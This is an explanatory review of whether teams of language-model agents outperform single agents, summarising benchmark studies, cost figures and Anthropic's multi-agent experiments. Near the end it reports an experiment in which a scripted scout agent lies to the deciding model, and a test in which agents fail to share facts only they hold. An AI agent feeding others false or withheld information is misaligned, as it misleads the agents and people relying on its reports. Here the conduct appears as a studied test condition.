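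In *Thinking Costs Tokens*, Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini answer 1,000 questions about financial reports, either in one call or through a multi-step system that plans its searches, drafts answers, checks them and repairs them. They tested budgets of up to 42,000 tokens, counting each token read as 0.17 of a token written to reflect prices. With 1,000 tokens, the single call scored 18.0% and the multi-step system 0.1%, because planning used up the budget. The multi-step system led by 24.0% to 20.6% at 1,500 tokens, and by about 44% to 40% at 42,000.

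The single call could never write more than 256 tokens, so it could spend a larger budget only on reading more of the report. This limit weakens the apparent evidence that multi-agent structure wins when given a large enough budget. The larger system could also draft several answers, and its checker applied fixed rules for citations, arithmetic and units instead of relying on another agent's opinion. Nolasque and colleagues note that they did not test a majority vote. A single model that could use all 42,000 tokens for reasoning would have been a much stronger baseline.

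## Questions that need searching, long documents or divided information

Most of the tests so far used questions that fit in a few hundred tokens, and the model answered from the question itself or from memory. That doesn't work for a question like "Who sits on the boards of these 20 software companies?" A model is unlikely to know all the current names, and the web pages that list them may be too long for it to handle well in one context. In other cases, different people or programs hold the facts, and no single agent sees them all.

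### Why searching could favour a team

To search, a model writes a query, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the results to the context. The model then reads them and decides what to do next. The results normally stay in the context, so the model reads them again on every later call.

Suppose each of the 20 companies requires reading three web pages of 3,000 tokens each. By the end, a single agent has 180,000 tokens of pages in its context and has read about 5.5 million tokens over 60 calls. If 20 agents take one company each, each holds at most 9,000 tokens of pages, and together they read about 360,000. They send only the names to a lead agent.

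*Building multi-agent systems*, by the AI developer Anthropic, similarly recommends a separate context for a subtask that produces more than 1,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant material, when it is clear in advance what to extract. In its example, one agent reads a customer's full order history and passes on a summary of 50 to 100 tokens.

A single agent could get much of this benefit by noting the names for one company, deleting the pages and moving on to the next company. It is also unclear how much clutter a model can tolerate. In Tran and Kiela's tests with damaged reasoning, the team outperformed the single model only when most of the text was corrupted.

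A team can certainly save time, though. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, treat a team like a group of computers that work on one job and coordinate by sending messages. A standard result about such groups, Amdahl's law, gives the largest possible gain in speed:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

Here n is the number of agents and s is the share of the work that must be done in order. In the question about board members, if planning the search and merging the results make up 10% of the work, five agents can finish about 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish more than 10 times as fast. For a chain of linked facts, like the question about *Frankenstein*'s author, s is close to 1. The formula leaves out the time agents spend on messages. It also covers only speed, and dividing the work improves accuracy only if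 a single agent would have run out of time or tokens.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested how much the type of task matters. Their first version, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, made up of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five designs and four benchmarks. They later added two benchmarks, for a total of 260 configurations, and published the work as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). These were the five designs:

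- A single agent works through one loop of up to ten steps.
- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralized team, an orchestrator gives work to three agents and combines what they return, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
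- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its agents can also send each other a limited number of messages.

Two of the benchmarks are close to question answering. Finance-Agent has 50 questions about companies, each of which would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes to research. BrowseComp-Plus, the search test that Jwalapuram and colleagues also used, contributed 100 questions. The others were WorkBench (office tasks), PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft), SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench (tasks at a computer's command line). The table shows average scores for five of the six benchmarks. Scores marked "about" are calculated from published percentage changes.

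| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Best team (%) | Worst team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralized) | about 55 (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralized) | about 21 (independent) |
| WorkBench | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralized) | about 56 (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
| PlanCraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

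On Terminal-Bench, the independent team scored 35.0% and the centralized team 27.8%, compared with 34.4% for the single agent. Across all benchmarks and team designs, the relative change from the single agent averaged −0.3% and ranged from −70% to +81%.

Finance-Agent questions are easy to divide among agents. In one example, the first agent researched regulation and news, the second read company filings, and the third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent went through the same kinds of source one at a time and covered less. The independent team gained about 20 points even though its agents exchanged no messages, so most of the best team's 28-point gain probably came from covering more material rather than from discussion.

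In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a diorite wall in three moves: looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two agents added only messages.

BrowseComp-Plus also requires searching, but the best team gained only 2.9 points. One reason may be that each question asks for one item that fits many conditions, which makes it harder to know in advance how to divide the search. Jwalapuram and colleagues found no gain on this benchmark when they compared teams against a five-sample vote.

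Kim and colleagues say they gave all the designs equal computing budgets, but some of their figures suggest otherwise. The limit was 10 steps for the single agent, 27 for the decentralized team and 45 for the agents in the centralized team. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, the centralized team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. The teams' losses on PlanCraft are convincing because they happened despite the extra turns. But extra turns may explain part of the gain on Finance-Agent, where nobody tested a single agent with 28 turns.

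The study also reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' transcripts and are not ratios of wrong answers. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 results to predict a system's score from the model, the task and the design. In this equation, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

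0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, expressed in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is positive when P is low and reaches zero at P = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that, the equation predicts that more agents will lower the score.

The threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if 0.236 were exact, the crossover could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The second coefficient, which makes the gain shrink as P rises, was no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the researchers allowed for similarity among results on the same benchmark. They say the finding survived this check because the single agent's score was still a significant predictor, but that only shows that teams tend to score higher where single agents do,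 which would be true without any threshold.

The threshold was better tested on new results from the two added benchmarks, where it correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). Each combination had only 20 tasks, so each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. The journal version describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

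The 45% threshold has exceptions in both directions. The decentralized team gained 3.5 points on WorkBench, although the single agent already scored well above 45%. Teams gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below 45%. Tran and Kiela's single models also mostly scored below 45% on multi-hop questions, and teams rarely beat them. A low single-agent score is therefore a reason to try a team only if the work also divides into parts.

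### How well the equation predicts

Kim and colleagues calculated R², the share of the variation in scores that an equation explains, on results they had left out of the fitting. The first version, which Google Research summarised in January 2026, had an R² of 0.513 on four benchmarks. With six benchmarks, R² fell to 0.373, or 0.413 with a different measure of the model's ability. An equation with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of how agents coordinate added very little.

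The equation did better at choosing between designs. It picked the best one for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based only on the model's ability. But these configurations came from the same benchmarks as the ones used for fitting. Kim and colleagues also tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

| Model | Single agent (%) | Centralized (%) | Decentralized (%) | Hybrid (%) |
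|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 48 | 48 | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34 | 48 | 40 | 40 |

The equation predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, with a score of 56%, and it was wrong each time. The 45% threshold predicted the results better. The two Gemini models were below it and gained 14 points with their best team, while GPT-5.2 was at the threshold and gained only three. With 100 questions, a 14-point lead is about two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, and picking the best of several teams after seeing the scores inflates the lead. Even so, these gains are a reason not to assume that teams stop being useful for searching as models improve.

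### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic reported a larger gain in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 post about the research feature of its Claude assistant. A lead agent analyses the request, plans the research and starts several subagents that search at the same time. The lead agent combines their findings, and a separate agent adds citations. In Anthropic's internal tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

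In one example from the post, similar to the question about company boards, the task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large US companies. The team divided the task among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed. Simon Willison, a programmer who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until he read the post, quotes this example on his blog.

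The 90.2% is a relative gain, like the figures for AutoAgents. If the score is a percentage, the single agent scored at most about 52.6%, since a 90.2% increase on anything higher would exceed 100%. The rise could have been from 20% to 38%, or from 50% to 95%. A language model judged the answers, which were research reports, for factual accuracy, source quality and use of tools. Length may again have affected the judge's scores, because a team that has read more pages may well write more.

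Anthropic also reported that an agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as a single agent. The Decoder reports that token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance. Much of the gain may therefore come from reading and writing more, which a single agent could also do with a larger token budget if it could keep its context in order. Separate contexts may still be the easiest way to use that many tokens productively.

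The developer sells the product it evaluated and chose the questions itself, so its evaluation is weaker evidence than a test that others can repeat. It did test the kind of work where a team should do best. Independent tests have found smaller or less certain gains on searching. On GAIA, for example, one team led by less than two standard errors. The expert-built team's gain on share-price problems was much larger, at 40 points, but it depended on a person working out how to divide the problems.

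Teams can also be expensive for other kinds of work. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), teams building 50 web applications from written specifications cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents and scored significantly higher in only one of four settings.

### Whether the searchers need to talk

Agents that search in parallel do not necessarily have to communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this in which agents looked for software flaws, a search that can be done in many places at once. In one version, each agent searched its own part of the code without contact with the others. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings.

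With Claude Mythos Preview, the separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, and the 45 agents with a forum found 266 using 27 million. But about half of the 266 were outside the parts of the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within those parts, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The forum apparently helped mainly by letting agents choose to look where flaws were easier to find. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so together they found more than either did alone.

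Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices, which wastes effort in a search. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a software project the same name. Subagents with identical instructions may similarly open the same pages, so a lead agent helps by assigning each one different companies or sources, even if the subagents never message each other.

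### Facts divided among four agents

Anthropic also ran the most direct test of divided information. It used a "hidden profile", a type of problem that psychologists developed to study groups of people. Four copies of a model had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates, investments or properties. All four knew the facts that favoured the worse option, while the facts that favoured the better one were split among them.

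For example, four agents might have to choose between two houses, A and B. All four are told that A is cheaper, larger and closer to the station. Each is also told about one problem with A that the others aren't told about: a damp cellar, a roof that needs replacing, a new road that will pass the garden, or the seller's legal dispute over the land. Each agent has three points in favour of A and one against it, so each would probably choose A. Together they have four serious points against it, and should choose B.

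The agents discussed the options and then voted. Anthropic counted the group as right if most of the votes went to the better option, and ran 400 rounds per model. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17% to 36%. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so most of these groups did about as well as chance or worse.

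With every model, a single agent given all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. The models could therefore weigh the facts correctly, and the groups' mistakes came from the discussion. Anthropic points to a similar pattern in people. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members either don't mention the facts that only they have or don't insist on them once the others agree.

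In theory, the agents could have avoided any loss by each listing all their facts in their first message. A program could make agents do this, or collect the facts itself and give them to one model. The test measured what agents do when they decide for themselves what to share. In a system like Anthropic's research feature, a lead agent instead tells each subagent what to find.

The test was also designed to make discussion fail, with the shared facts always favouring the wrong option. A long report split at random among four agents will rarely mislead them so consistently. A group that is right 85% of the time is also probably much more accurate than an agent with only its own facts. The result supports a narrower rule, that all the facts should go in one context whenever they fit. A team is a reasonable choice if they don't fit, or if privacy or ownership keeps them apart.

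*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) also reports that models which solved mazes well alone often did much worse when they had to solve them together.

An agent that depends on reports from others also has to decide which to believe. In another Anthropic experiment, a model made decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. The scouts followed a script, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped enough for a careful reader to notice contradictions, but the model was not told that a scout might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to about 62%. A lead agent faces a similar problem when a subagent misreads a web page, since it sees only the summary. Sending two subagents to the same source would let it compare their reports, but this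 uses up some of the tokens and time that dividing the search was meant to save.
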